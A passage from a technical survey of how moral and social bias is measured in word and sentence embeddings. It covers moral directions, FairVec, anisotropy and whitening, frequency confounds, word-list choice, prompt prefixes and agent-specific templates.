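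Plain averaging mostly fails, while every trained encoder reaches at least 0.74. The human answers are the same in every column. They come from the original online study, which was in English and had no groups of Arabic or Czech speakers. A Czech score of 0.81 therefore measures how closely a Czech model matches answers given in English. Czech speakers might have answered differently, so the scores don't establish that models in all five languages encode similar moral judgments.

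Hämmerl and colleagues also trained the models on the same material, using one English collection of sentence pairs and translations of it for the other languages. After this training, the scores of the five single-language models correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.92. Some of that agreement may come from the shared sentences. In the multilingual model, the German and Chinese scores correlated with the English scores at 0.95 and 0.94, compared with 0.89 and 0.91 for the separate models. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that English may be interfering with the other languages in the multilingual model.

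### What training on sentence pairs contributes

The training pairs are labeled only for whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other, not for morality. Learning to spot contradictions could still affect a moral score. Models that learn from context alone tend to give opposites similar vectors, because words like *love* and *hate* fit into many of the same sentences. An encoder trained to distinguish contradictory sentences has to move the vectors of such words apart, which would widen the kind of difference that MoralDirection measures.

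On this account, the training may add information about approval or bring out information that the model already had. The exceptions in the table suggest the second, at least for some models: with plain averaging, the Chinese model reached 0.70 and mBERT reached 0.65 in English. Where plain averaging failed, the first component may have captured a property unrelated to approval, such as whether a verb is rare enough to split into several tokens. A classifier trained to predict the human answers from the vectors of models without this training could settle the question, since it would find the information anywhere in the space.

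Finer moral distinctions seem to need more specific training. *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) plotted the sentence vectors of tweets that people had labelled with virtues and vices, such as care and harm. Further training with these labels gave each virtue and vice its own cluster, more distinct than in the original encoder, while further training without them produced no visible clusters. The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so they show prominent distinctions but could miss weaker ones.

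Sentence-pair training also leaves some errors uncorrected. In further tests, including one on film subtitles, Hämmerl and colleagues found that the scores depended heavily on individual words and were often wrong for sentences with negation.

### FairVec: one vector built from opposites

Instead of letting an analysis find the direction, a researcher can write it down. Izzidien (2021), in *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations*, did this for fairness. The paper starts from the golden rule: people consider an act fair if they would accept having it done to them. It argues from work in psychology that such judgements involve responsibility, emotion, benefit and consequences, and it represents each of these by a pair of opposites in GloVe:

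FairVec = (responsibility − irresponsibility) + (joy − pain) + (beneficial − harmful) + (liberty − prison)

The last pair replaces *reward* and *sanction* because *sanction* has two meanings and the new words are more common in everyday language. A verb's score is its cosine similarity with FairVec, and a score above zero counts as fair.

A verb scores high if it is near *responsibility*, *joy*, *beneficial* and *liberty* and far from their opposites. Multiplying out the dot product shows that, apart from differences in vector length, this score is the association from WEAT, an older method, with four words in each attribute set.

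Izzidien tested FairVec on 188 Dos and Don'ts from the Moral Choice Machine project. It put 89 of the 96 Dos and 91 of the 92 Don'ts on the correct side. The paper reports this as an F1 score, which combines two rates: how many of the verbs that the method calls fair are Dos, and how many of the Dos it finds. With 89 correct Dos, one false alarm and seven misses,

F1 = 2 × 89 / (2 × 89 + 1 + 7) = 0.957

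or 95.7 on a scale of 100. Replacing *joy* with *joyous* raised the score to 97.0. In verbs, this is a drop from eight errors to five. *Destroy* moved to the correct side and *care* to the wrong one. Since Izzidien made the change on the same verbs that had exposed the errors, the higher figure is not an independent result. The paper itself asks who should determine the correct wording.

A bigger problem is that the Dos and Don'ts are labels of pleasantness rather than fairness, and FairVec is largely a sum of pleasant words minus unpleasant ones. So the high F1 score mainly shows that two measures of pleasantness agree. To see whether the method works on other texts, Izzidien repeated the test with word2vec vectors trained on Google News and again got 0.97. But the original selection of verbs had used the same kind of vectors, so this was an easy test.

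The ranking of the verbs supports the same suspicion. In the version with *joy*, the least fair of the 188 "verbs" was *gangrene*, at −0.264. It scored as less fair than *torture* and much less fair than *murder*, at −0.199, although gangrene is a horrible disease and not something people do to each other. Izzidien also compared the scores with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a word is. On GloVe, the correlation was 0.85 for a short list of verbs and 0.71 for the full list. Izzidien expected some correlation, because people have feelings about fair and unfair acts, and argues that only a complete match would make FairVec a mere sentiment measure. That standard is too strict, because even two sentiment programs would not match completely if they used different dictionaries.

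The most direct measure of fairness, the difference between *fair* and *unfair*, did much worse. Izzidien found that it put many verbs on the wrong side and had a correlation of just 0.047 with VADER. Single pairs from FairVec also made more mistakes than the full sum, and *liberty* minus *prison* alone classed *damage* as fair. Izzidien concludes that fairness has several components and that a measure needs all of them. There are at least two other explanations. *Fair* is also used for weather, hair and public events, which makes its vector a poor measure of justice. And if the test verbs differ in pleasantness, adding more pairs of pleasant and unpleasant words should improve the result however many components fairness has. The paper also scores short sentences with an agent and a patient by adding up their word vectors.

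### A map with two regions

Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, applied the idea to sentence embeddings of 1,536 numbers from a model based on GPT-3.5. The fairness axis is the sum of five differences between sentence embeddings, such as "it was beneficial" minus "it was harmful". Fitz then mapped a set of sentences, half of which human judges had rated fair and half unfair. The map split into a fair region and an unfair one, which Fitz takes as a sign that the model had developed a moral dimension during training.

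The way the map is made weakens this conclusion. The procedure projects every sentence onto the fairness axis and cuts the axis into overlapping intervals. Within each interval it groups similar sentences into clusters, and it connects two clusters if they share a sentence. Sentences from opposite ends of the axis can never share a cluster, so the map is bound to run from unfair to fair. A gap in the middle would be likely in any collection of clearly fair and clearly unfair examples. The axis does appear to separate the two kinds of sentence, but the map is not independent evidence of this. Drawing a second map from an unrelated axis, such as formality, would show whether the two regions still appear.

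### Moral, or good in general?

More recent studies use the vectors that a language model computes for each token after each layer. Researchers now often skip principal component analysis and define the direction as the difference between the average vector for good actions and the average vector for bad actions.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) built a moral direction from 48 virtuous and 48 harmful actions. They projected 464 other scenarios onto it, and the resulting positions correlated with people's moral ratings but not with ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals or the wetness of weather. This is a stricter check than MoralDirection had, because a direction that only sorted sentences by some general quality would have failed it.

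Cho and colleagues then tested whether the models separate moral value from other kinds of value. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very bad to very good, and made four versions of each with progressively more grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated (r = 0.05). For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, it rated a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 and a grammatically correct sentence about paying for clean water 9.29. The closed models in the study did not confuse grammar with morality, but some, including GPT-5.4 nano, rated objects as less valuable when they appeared next to a wrongful act.

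The same overlap appeared inside almost all the open models the study examined. A sentence's position on the moral direction predicted its position on the grammatical and economic directions. Reversing the moral component of the models' vectors made their grammar and price ratings more accurate, so the overlap affects their answers. The researchers report that valence does not explain the link between moral and economic value, though they acknowledge that a moral direction may partly reflect valence.

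*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) separates moral norms from other norms more carefully. The researchers wrote minimal pairs in which one version is better than the other, for reasons that vary from pair to pair. Comforting rather than mocking a crying child is a moral matter, greeting rather than avoiding the host at a party is a matter of etiquette, and checking rather than trusting a surprising statistic is a matter of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers then ran them through 14 open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

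In all 14 models, adding a single direction to the model's internal vector shifted moral judgements, judgements by other norms and plain descriptions of good and bad things. The model parts that produced the moral answers contributed as much to answers about the other norms (ratio 1.00, with a margin from 0.92 to 1.07). A direction that separates mocking a child from comforting one is therefore likely to separate bad manners from good ones too. These results come from models completing text, and a sentence encoder might differ. But they are consistent with the findings of MoralDirection and FairVec, and suggest that "evaluative direction" would be a safer name than "moral direction".

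The study also found that the wording of prompts can skew results. Earlier work had identified "moral features", patterns inside a model that respond to moral text. Liga and colleagues measured the average response of 91 such features in one small model. It was 0.150 for moral phrases ending in "is morally" but 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally". For neutral phrases, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when they ended in "morally", so the features were mostly detecting that word. The same problem would affect a comparison of moral questions with neutral statements, but MoralDirection avoids it because every verb appears in the same ten questions and the wording cancels out.

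### One direction or several

A single direction separates clearly good acts from clearly bad ones fairly well, as the correlations of about 0.8 show. It does not distinguish kinds of wrong, because cruelty and disloyalty can have the same position along it. Models do encode this distinction, since when Liga and colleagues asked them what a phrase was "a matter of", their answers matched the human raters' category 81% to 92% of the time. But the category had only a small influence on the verdict. In seven of eight models, removing or exchanging the direction that encodes it weakened the preference for the morally better version by 2% to 11%.

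Several studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into domains such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, to look for separate directions. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found a distinct direction for each of these five domains in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Moving a model's internal vectors along one of these directions changed its answers in the expected way. The researchers interpreted these results as support for the view that morality has several dimensions, against the rival theory that all of morality is about harm.

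The finding does not rule out a shared dimension, because of how they compute the directions. They subtract the average vector for other scenarios, such as those about the remaining foundations, from the average for, say, care. If all the scenarios share some component of wrongness, it disappears:

(shared + care) − (shared + others) = care − others

What remains must be about the differences. A common direction like the one Liga and colleagues describe could exist in the same models.

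*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) keeps what the foundations share by comparing each one with neutral sentences. It trained a simple classifier for each of six foundations (the five above and liberty) and compared the resulting directions in a model with about a billion parameters. The average cosine between the directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six other concepts, such as tense and formality. Moral directions therefore have something in common, though not much. If six vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of c, a single line can capture about (1 + 5c)/6 of their variation. With c = 0.26 this is 38%, compared with about 18% for random vectors, so using one direction would lose more than half of what distinguishes moral from neutral text.

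The part these directions share may reflect emotion. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson did not compare them with upsetting but morally neutral sentences, which would separate emotion from moral content. Unlike MoralDirection, these directions separate text about morality from text about other things, so a rescue and a murder could score equally high.

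A moral direction also depends on the source of the examples used to compute it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) computed a direction for moral content from each of three datasets. The direction from fables had a cosine of 0.53 with the pooled direction, and the one from everyday judgements only 0.36. The three directions did not reduce to one or two dimensions. A researcher who derives a direction from short verbs and applies it to stories may therefore be using the wrong direction, even if the encoder represents the morality of stories well.

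Adding more directions may still not be enough for hard cases. Reblitz-Richardson also trained classifiers on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain. If a model represented this dilemma as a mixture of care and authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane that those two directions span. On average, only about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for planes from unrelated foundations. The true share is probably higher, because much of a 2,048-dimensional direction is noise when the classifier is trained on just 16 pairs of sentences.

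## What moves a score besides bias

WEAT, the Moral Choice Machine and MoralDirection compute scores from the angles between vectors or from their positions along a line. Besides bias, the shape of the embedding space, the frequency of a name, the choice of defining words, the settings of the encoder and the wording of a template can each raise a score, lower it or reverse its sign.

### Vectors in a narrow cone

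In many models, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy, and Ethayarajh found it in every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. It arises when all the vectors share a large component. In the invented example below, the third number is 10 for every word in the vocabulary, so it carries no information about meaning.

| Word | Full vector | Cosine with w | Without the shared component | Cosine with w |
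|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | (1, 0, 10) | – | (1, 0) | – |
| a | (3, 1, 10) | 0.977 | (3, 1) | 0.949 |
| b | (1, 1, 10) | 0.995 | (1, 1) | 0.707 |

Both cosines with w are close to 1 when the shared component is included, and b's is higher, but a's is higher once the component is removed. The order changes because the three full vectors point almost the same way, and the small angles between them depend mostly on how far apart their tips are. In the first two dimensions, a points in nearly the same direction as w, but its tip is further from w's tip than b's is.

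A change in the order of the cosines can distort a WEAT score, but high cosines alone would not. The test subtracts one average cosine from another, so an equal rise in all of them cancels out, and the effect size does not depend on their scale.

Anisotropy affects bias measures much more when they don't subtract one similarity from another. *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020) applied several published measures of gender bias to a list of professions in eleven sets of vectors. The smaller version of RoBERTa was the most biased of the eleven, at 0.855, on a measure that averages the cosines between professions and gendered words. It was the least biased, at 0.008, on a measure that takes the difference between a profession's closeness to male words and its closeness to female words. The paper presents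 this as a disagreement between definitions of bias, but anisotropy probably explains much of it, because nearly all of RoBERTa's vectors are close to one another.

### Whitening

The usual correction is whitening, which rescales the space so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If μ is the average of a large sample of vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix (a table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together), the new vector is

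z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Whitening subtracts the average, finds the uncorrelated directions along which the vectors vary, divides each vector's position along each direction by the standard deviation along that direction, and rotates everything back. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 1 along another. Measured from the average, the vectors (20, 1) and (20, −1) have a cosine of 0.995. Whitening turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

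In a study from August 2026, Ono and colleagues whitened the vectors of seven models and reran the ten original WEAT tests on each. Two of the models, both called SimCSE, are BERT and RoBERTa trained further to spread sentence vectors apart. The table gives the average cosine between random vectors before whitening, then three effect sizes before and after.

| Model | Average cosine | Instruments, weapons: pleasantness | European American, African American names: pleasantness | Male, female names: career |
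|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 1.63 → 1.03 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 1.89 → 1.81 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1.30 → 1.16 | 0.95 → 0.24 | 1.72 → 1.63 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 1.25 → 1.34 | 0.50 → 0.32 | 1.55 → 1.12 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 1.47 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.93 | 1.61 → 0.99 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.34 → 1.11 | 0.55 → −0.30 | 0.99 → 1.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.11 → 0.81 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 1.44 → 1.17 |
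| GPT-2 | 0.997 | −0.87 → 1.05 | 1.24 → 0.57 | 0.30 → 0.59 |

Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the losses came from the three tests of race, but those tests share names or pleasant words, so the losses are not independent. Four of the gains came from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on flowers or musical instruments. In the raw GPT-2 vectors, weapons were even closer to pleasant words than instruments were. This supports the suspicion that some early null results for contextual models reflected poor measurement rather than an absence of bias.

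Whitening does not always make a score more accurate. The evidence that it helps is strong for GPT-2, where it raised the correlation between the model's cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62 on one benchmark. For SimCSE-RoBERTa, it left the word-similarity results about the same but nearly eliminated the association of instruments with pleasantness. All six other models show that association after whitening, so the procedure may have removed real information from SimCSE-RoBERTa. For the contextual models, Ono and colleagues also estimated μ and Σ from sentences, although the test vectors stand for single words, and they did not try other reference texts. They recommend reporting both raw and whitened scores.

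### Common words and rare names

In a Wikipedia corpus of 1.7 billion words, *she* appears 3.5 million times and *hers* 5,706 times, so the vector for *hers* is learned from far fewer examples. Rare words have noisier vectors and also tend to lie in a different region of the space from common ones, so two words can be close partly because they are about equally common. The cause of this separation is not fully settled.

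Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, separated the effect of frequency from that of association. They scored each word in the Wikipedia vocabulary by its average cosine with eight female words minus its average cosine with eight male words. Common words leaned male in both word2vec and GloVe. To test whether this pattern was real, they shuffled all the words of the corpus at random and retrained the models, using five shuffles. Every word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no word could have a real association with either gender. Common words still leaned male, with large effects for words that appear more than about 10,000 times, and in GloVe rare words leaned female. The likely reason is that *he* is more than three times as common as *she*, so common words are closer to *he* in frequency.

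They recommend counting words directly, which needs no vectors:

score(x) = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

Here P(x | A) is the probability of finding x near one of the words in list A. Suppose *nurse* makes up 30 of every 100,000 words near female terms and 10 of every 100,000 near male terms. Its score is log 3, or 1.10, however often the text mentions men. In the shuffled corpora, this score did not clearly depend on frequency, although it was slightly skewed toward male terms throughout. But it is noisy for rare words and misses indirect associations. If a text links women with *caring* but never with *compassionate*, the counts show no association between women and *compassionate*, while an embedding might pick up the connection between the two adjectives.

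When the test words are names, the effect of word frequency can be mistaken for evidence of racism. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained word2vec on the combined tweets of 214 American metropolitan areas, then continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They computed a WEAT score for anti-Black bias in each area and compared it with five other measures of racial animus. The table shows how strongly the WEAT scores were related to these measures, without controls and with three sets of controls. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

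| Measure | No controls | Relative frequency of Black names | Black share of population | Standard controls, such as poverty and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.06 | 0.12* | 0.22* |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.10 | 0.16* | 0.14* |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.10* |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.18* |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12* |

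The negative numbers mean that areas with more racial resentment had less anti-Black bias by WEAT, which is already a warning about the scores. This happens because people use positive words more often than negative ones, so common words tend to lie near positive words in the embedding space and rare words near negative ones. Where few Black people live, tweets rarely contain Black names, so those names end up closer to unpleasant words, whatever the residents think of Black people.

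Controlling for the relative frequency of Black names removes most of the link with implicit bias. The paper reports the same for all five measures, but the evidence is weaker for segregation, where the estimate is −0.12 with every set of controls.

Besides controlling for frequency statistically, researchers can match the names in the two target sets by how common they are. Vallebueno and colleagues warn that curating word lists this way can make them less representative. Results for African American names that are as common as *Emily* may be poor evidence of how a model treats *Lakisha*.

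### Who decides what "unpleasant" means?

Every score also depends on the words that define its scale. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias. Seven of the papers reused earlier lists, and many gave little reason for their choices. A list for unpleasantness includes *divorce*, *jail*, *poverty* and *cancer*, which some texts may mention more often with one group for reasons unrelated to dislike. A list for domestic work contains *mom* and *mum*, so it will show a link with women in almost any text. A list for ugliness contains *fat* and *wrinkled*, which builds a stereotype into the measure.

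Researchers tested how much the choice of word list matters by training one set of vectors on reviews of romance novels and another on reviews of history books and biographies. In each set, they measured how close six published "female" lists were to unpleasant words. The six lists agreed reasonably well for romance but differed widely for history and biography. A scholar asking whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre could find a clear difference with one list and none with another.

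Some pairs of word lists cannot separate the groups they represent. One published pair lists Black and white surnames from American census data, and *Harris* and *Robinson* appear on both lists. Antoniak and Mimno computed the line from one list to the other, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and measured how far apart the two lists' average ranks were on a scale from 0 to 1. The surnames scored 0.05, while lists for career and family scored 0.93.

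The gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues depends on how the words are paired. With pairs such as *she* and *he*, one direction captured much more of the variation than any other. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the same words into different pairs, no single direction stood out. With words for social class, the leading direction captured more of the variation for shuffled pairs than for sensible ones such as *richest* and *poorest*, so a direction that captures much of the variation does not necessarily measure the intended concept.

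Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, had to rebuild the code from scratch for their independent replication, which confirmed most of these results. The original paper reported that a single direction captures less of the variation when the two lists are similar in meaning, but the replication found this only for Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, not for the book reviews.

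The basic remedy is to repeat a test with several equally plausible word lists for the same concept. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes how to generate candidate words with a language model, check them against written criteria and favour those that are common in the text under study. This makes the choices easier to inspect, but the language model could add its own stereotypes to the list. Researchers should also check internal consistency, which *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* defines as agreement among the individual words in a list. For example, researchers can learn little about the arts from an average score if *poetry* leans female and *sculpture* leans male.

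### Layers and pooling

A bias score can depend on which layer of a language model the vectors come from. Bommasani and colleagues measured gender bias at every layer of BERT. The average cosine with gendered words rose steadily until the second-to-last layer. A measure based on straight-line distance was high near both ends of the model and low in the middle, while the difference in cosines barely changed across layers.

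At least two of these curves may have little to do with gender. Straight-line distance depends on the lengths of the vectors, and once Bommasani and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length, its results matched those of the flat measure. The average cosine may rise simply because the upper layers are more anisotropic. Bias scores also vary with model size. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT were trained on the same text but showed clearly different patterns of bias, so a score does not reflect the training text alone.

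Researchers who want one vector per word from a contextual model must also choose what text to give it. Bommasani and colleagues found that a word on its own works poorly, probably because words rarely appear alone in the model's training data. Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences works better. On a small benchmark, the correlation between the smaller BERT's cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.52 with about five sentences per word to 0.73 with about 250, above word2vec's 0.68. But the sentences add their own associations, so a test should draw them from the same source for every word.

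### Instruction prefixes

Many current embedding models expect a short instruction or label in front of the text. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) report that E5 uses "query:" for questions and "passage:" for documents. Nomic has separate labels for searching, classification and clustering, and uses none for comparing sentences. Someone who repeats the Moral Choice Machine with E5 therefore has to decide whether to label the answer "Yes, it is." as a passage.

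The instruction given to an embedding model can change how evenly its vectors spread. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured this by embedding 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even and values near 0 mean strong anisotropy. gte-Qwen2, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, scored 0.078 with instructions for sentence similarity and 0.005 with those for classification. Nomic's scores were closer together, at 0.21 and 0.16. A bias score from gte-Qwen2 could therefore be much more distorted under one instruction than under another.

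Rewording the instruction for a task can also change a model's score. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models on 11 tasks with about 40 wordings each. The standard deviation of a model's scores on a task was typically 2% to 6% of the mean, but in some cases it was 30% to 45%. One model rose from fifth to third place when it used its best wording and the other models kept their default ones.

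Embeddings of single words are especially sensitive to how the word is entered, which is a problem when running WEAT on current models. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that adding spaces around a word raised a Qwen model's agreement with human similarity ratings by 0.21 on one benchmark and lowered that of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large by 0.17 on another. Most models did best when the word was put in a phrase such as "Represent the semantic concept:".

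*Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) found little sign, in a small Qwen embedding model, that a relevant instruction focuses the embedding on the right aspect of the text. Relevant instructions left the similarity between a query and its correct answer about the same on average, and the instructions that moved the vectors least tended to give the best results.

None of these studies measured social or moral bias, so how far a prefix would move a bias score is unknown. A sensible precaution is to use the real application's prefix on every sentence in the test, then repeat the test with several other wordings. Comparisons between models are harder to control. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026), for example, one model received "Instruct: Cluster similar statements" and another "task: sentence similarity". If both had received the same prefix, at least one would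 not have had its recommended input.

### A margin of error for other words

WEAT's permutation test only reshuffles the target words the researcher chose, so it doesn't estimate how much the score would vary with other names. It also never varies the attribute words.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak address part of this with a hierarchical model, which estimates both an average for each target word and an overall average. They model each cosine distance instead of averaging first, so disagreement among the attribute words widens the margin of error. They applied the model to word lists for religion, gender and race, with neutral words as controls. The margins were fairly wide, most differences between stereotyped and control words were small, and results varied a lot between target words. They conclude that researchers need longer lists.

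With constructed sentences, the templates are a sample too. Suppose a test puts n pairs of names into each of m templates and averages the gap between the two names in a pair. The variance of that average is approximately

V(names)/n + V(templates)/m + V(rest)/(n × m)

In an invented example, a test uses eight name pairs and six templates. The gap has a standard deviation of 0.04 between name pairs and 0.03 between templates, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.02. The formula gives a 95% margin of about ±0.037. Treating the 48 sentence pairs as independent would give ±0.015, making an average gap of 0.03 look clearly different from zero when it is not. Increasing the number of name pairs to 100 narrows the correct margin only to ±0.025, because there are still only six templates.

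Researchers can estimate this margin by resampling. They draw eight name pairs at random from the eight, allowing repeats, and six templates from the six in the same way. They then average the gap over all combinations of the drawn pairs and templates, repeat both steps thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. If the score uses attribute words, they should redraw those too. The result is rough with only six templates, but this method counts each template as one choice rather than as eight separate pieces of evidence.

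Writing new test material is a stronger check than drawing a new sample from existing material. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used this check when testing language models that make hiring decisions. For nine concepts, a language model rewrote the test variations from scratch three times, and the estimated bias had an average standard deviation of only 0.64 percentage points. This is reassuring for this test, although the model that wrote the variations may make similar choices each time.

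Resampling cannot correct a flaw shared by a whole list. If every African American name in a test is rarer than every European American name, each new sample will have the same imbalance, so the score can have a narrow margin of error and still mostly measure name frequency.

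## How the identity of the agent changes the score

The Moral Choice Machine and MoralDirection score acts with questions like "Should I lie?" and "Is it okay to lie?" The agent in the first kind of question is always *I*, and the second kind has no agent. Some of the phrases that Schramowski and colleagues scored, such as *divorce my wife* and *marry my boyfriend*, suggest who is speaking. But the templates never vary the agent, so they cannot show whether lying scores lower for a banker than for a nurse.

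The agent's identity matters because moral rules usually apply to someone. Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias*, define a norm as having a condition, an agent, and an action that the agent may, must or must not perform. They gave language models prompts such as "If I were stealing from others that would be …", along with versions for *you* and *they*. After training on a new task, GPT-Neo-2.7B, an early open model, gave contradictory answers to first-person prompts and plain ones like "Stealing from others is …" in 76.7% of cases. The first-person prompt adds an agent but also makes the act hypothetical, so either change could explain the contradictions.

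### Crossing agents with acts

A cleaner test gives the agent its own slot, as in "The [agent] helped the neighbour", and combines every agent on one list with every act on another. The double-bind tests combined gender with success at work in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents have these moral scores:

| | Helping | Hurting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.05 |
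| Agent B | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Gap (A minus B) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The overall agent gap is 0.15, but it is 0.10 for helping and 0.20 for hurting. Statisticians call the difference between those two gaps an interaction.

The overall gap may have nothing to do with what the agents do. If B is *politician*, a word that often appears in texts about scandals, its vector may lie towards the unacceptable end of the scale. It would then lower the score of any sentence that contains it, even "The politician fed the cat." This is easiest to see with an encoder that averages word vectors and a score that measures position along a moral direction m. For two agents with the word vectors a and b, in sentences of n words,

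gap = (a − b) · m / n

The act does not appear in the formula, so the gap is the same for helping, hurting and feeding the cat.

A double standard means, more specifically, that the same act counts more heavily against one agent than against another. In the illustration, B scores 0.10 lower than A for helping and 0.20 lower for hurting. If the score is a position along a line, a fixed association of the noun cannot explain the extra 0.10, so a gap that varies with the act comes closer to a double standard.

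Cosine similarity can make the gap between two agents vary from act to act even when the vectors simply add up. In another invented example, the scale runs along (1, 0). Agent A contributes (1, 1) to a sentence and agent B contributes (0, 1), while *helped* contributes (3, 0) and *hurt* contributes (−3, 0). A's dot product with the scale is 1 higher than B's for both acts. But the cosines for A and B are 0.970 and 0.949 for helping, and −0.894 and −0.949 for hurting, so the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.05. Cosines change little near 1 and −1, which compresses some gaps more than others. A researcher who finds an interaction in cosines should check whether it also appears in the dot products. This check doesn't work if the model has already scaled its vectors to length 1.

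In current embedding models, most of an agent's effect seems to be the same across sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, embedded sentences like "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They then approximated each vector as the sum of separate contributions from the subject, verb and object. This sum accounted for more than 90% of the variation in all three embedding models they tested. Changing only the subject shifted ModernBERT's vectors in nearly the same direction across sentences (the average cosine between shifts was 0.89).

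Replacing *actor* with *linguist* should therefore change a moral score by roughly the same amount whatever the verb. Any double standard would have to be in the variation that the sum does not capture. That variation is small overall, but a moral direction is only one line through a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the variation could be larger along that line. Zhang and McCoy did not compute moral scores, so this is still an open question.

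### Neutral sentences as a control

To estimate how much a noun contributes by itself, researchers can score it in sentences where the agent does nothing good or bad. An early source of such sentences is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built from 11 templates. Four are neutral:

- I saw [person] in the market.
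- I talked to [person] yesterday.
- [Person] goes to the school in our neighborhood.
- [Person] has two children.

The other seven templates contain an emotion word, as in "[Person] made me feel [emotion]." The person slot takes 60 names and phrases, such as *Latisha*, *Adam*, *my daughter* and *my son*, and each of the seven templates combines them with 20 emotion words. Together, all the templates produce 8,640 sentences.

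The corpus was used to test 219 entries in a competition for programs that rate the emotion in tweets. Among the 46 entries that rated anger, 21 gave significantly higher scores to sentences about women, 13 to sentences about men, and 12 showed no significant difference. The differences were small. For the 21 entries that scored sentences about women higher, the pairs in which the woman's sentence scored higher differed by an average of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The significance test treated 1,584 comparisons as independent, although they came from only ten pairs of phrases and one pair of averages over names. As with SEAT, this makes small differences look more certain than they are.

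*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) says the corpus is often used to test sentiment and toxicity classifiers. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (2022) introduced four similar corpora in English, Spanish and Arabic, and found significant biases in five models, including some for combinations of traits such as race and gender. But the original corpus covers emotions rather than conduct. Its sentences describe people who feel angry or make someone else angry, but nobody who steals or keeps a promise. Its main test also averages over all the emotion words, so it measures a general gap rather than differences for particular emotions.

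The neutral templates are still useful for a moral test. Suppose that agents A and B from the first illustration average 0.04 and −0.06 in neutral sentences, a gap of 0.10. Subtracting this neutral gap from the earlier gaps leaves 0 for helping and 0.10 for hurting. The subtraction does not change the difference between the two gaps, but it shows that B's extra penalty comes from the hurting sentences.

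The neutral sentences should match the moral ones in length and structure, like minimal pairs. "The nurse saw the neighbour" would be a good match for "The nurse hurt the neighbour". Some of the corpus's neutral sentences are less neutral than they look. *This girl* is one of the phrases for the person slot, and "This girl has two children" is likely to suggest a social problem.

With many agents, the scores are hard to compare directly because they vary much more between acts than between agents. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) handles this by subtracting a model's average rating for each act. In the illustration, the scores for A and B would become 0.05 and −0.05 for helping, and 0.10 and −0.10 for hurting. That study varied who was talking to the chatbot, not who performed the act. It found that the wrongness ratings from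 two small commercial models varied with the user's role.

### Who did what to whom

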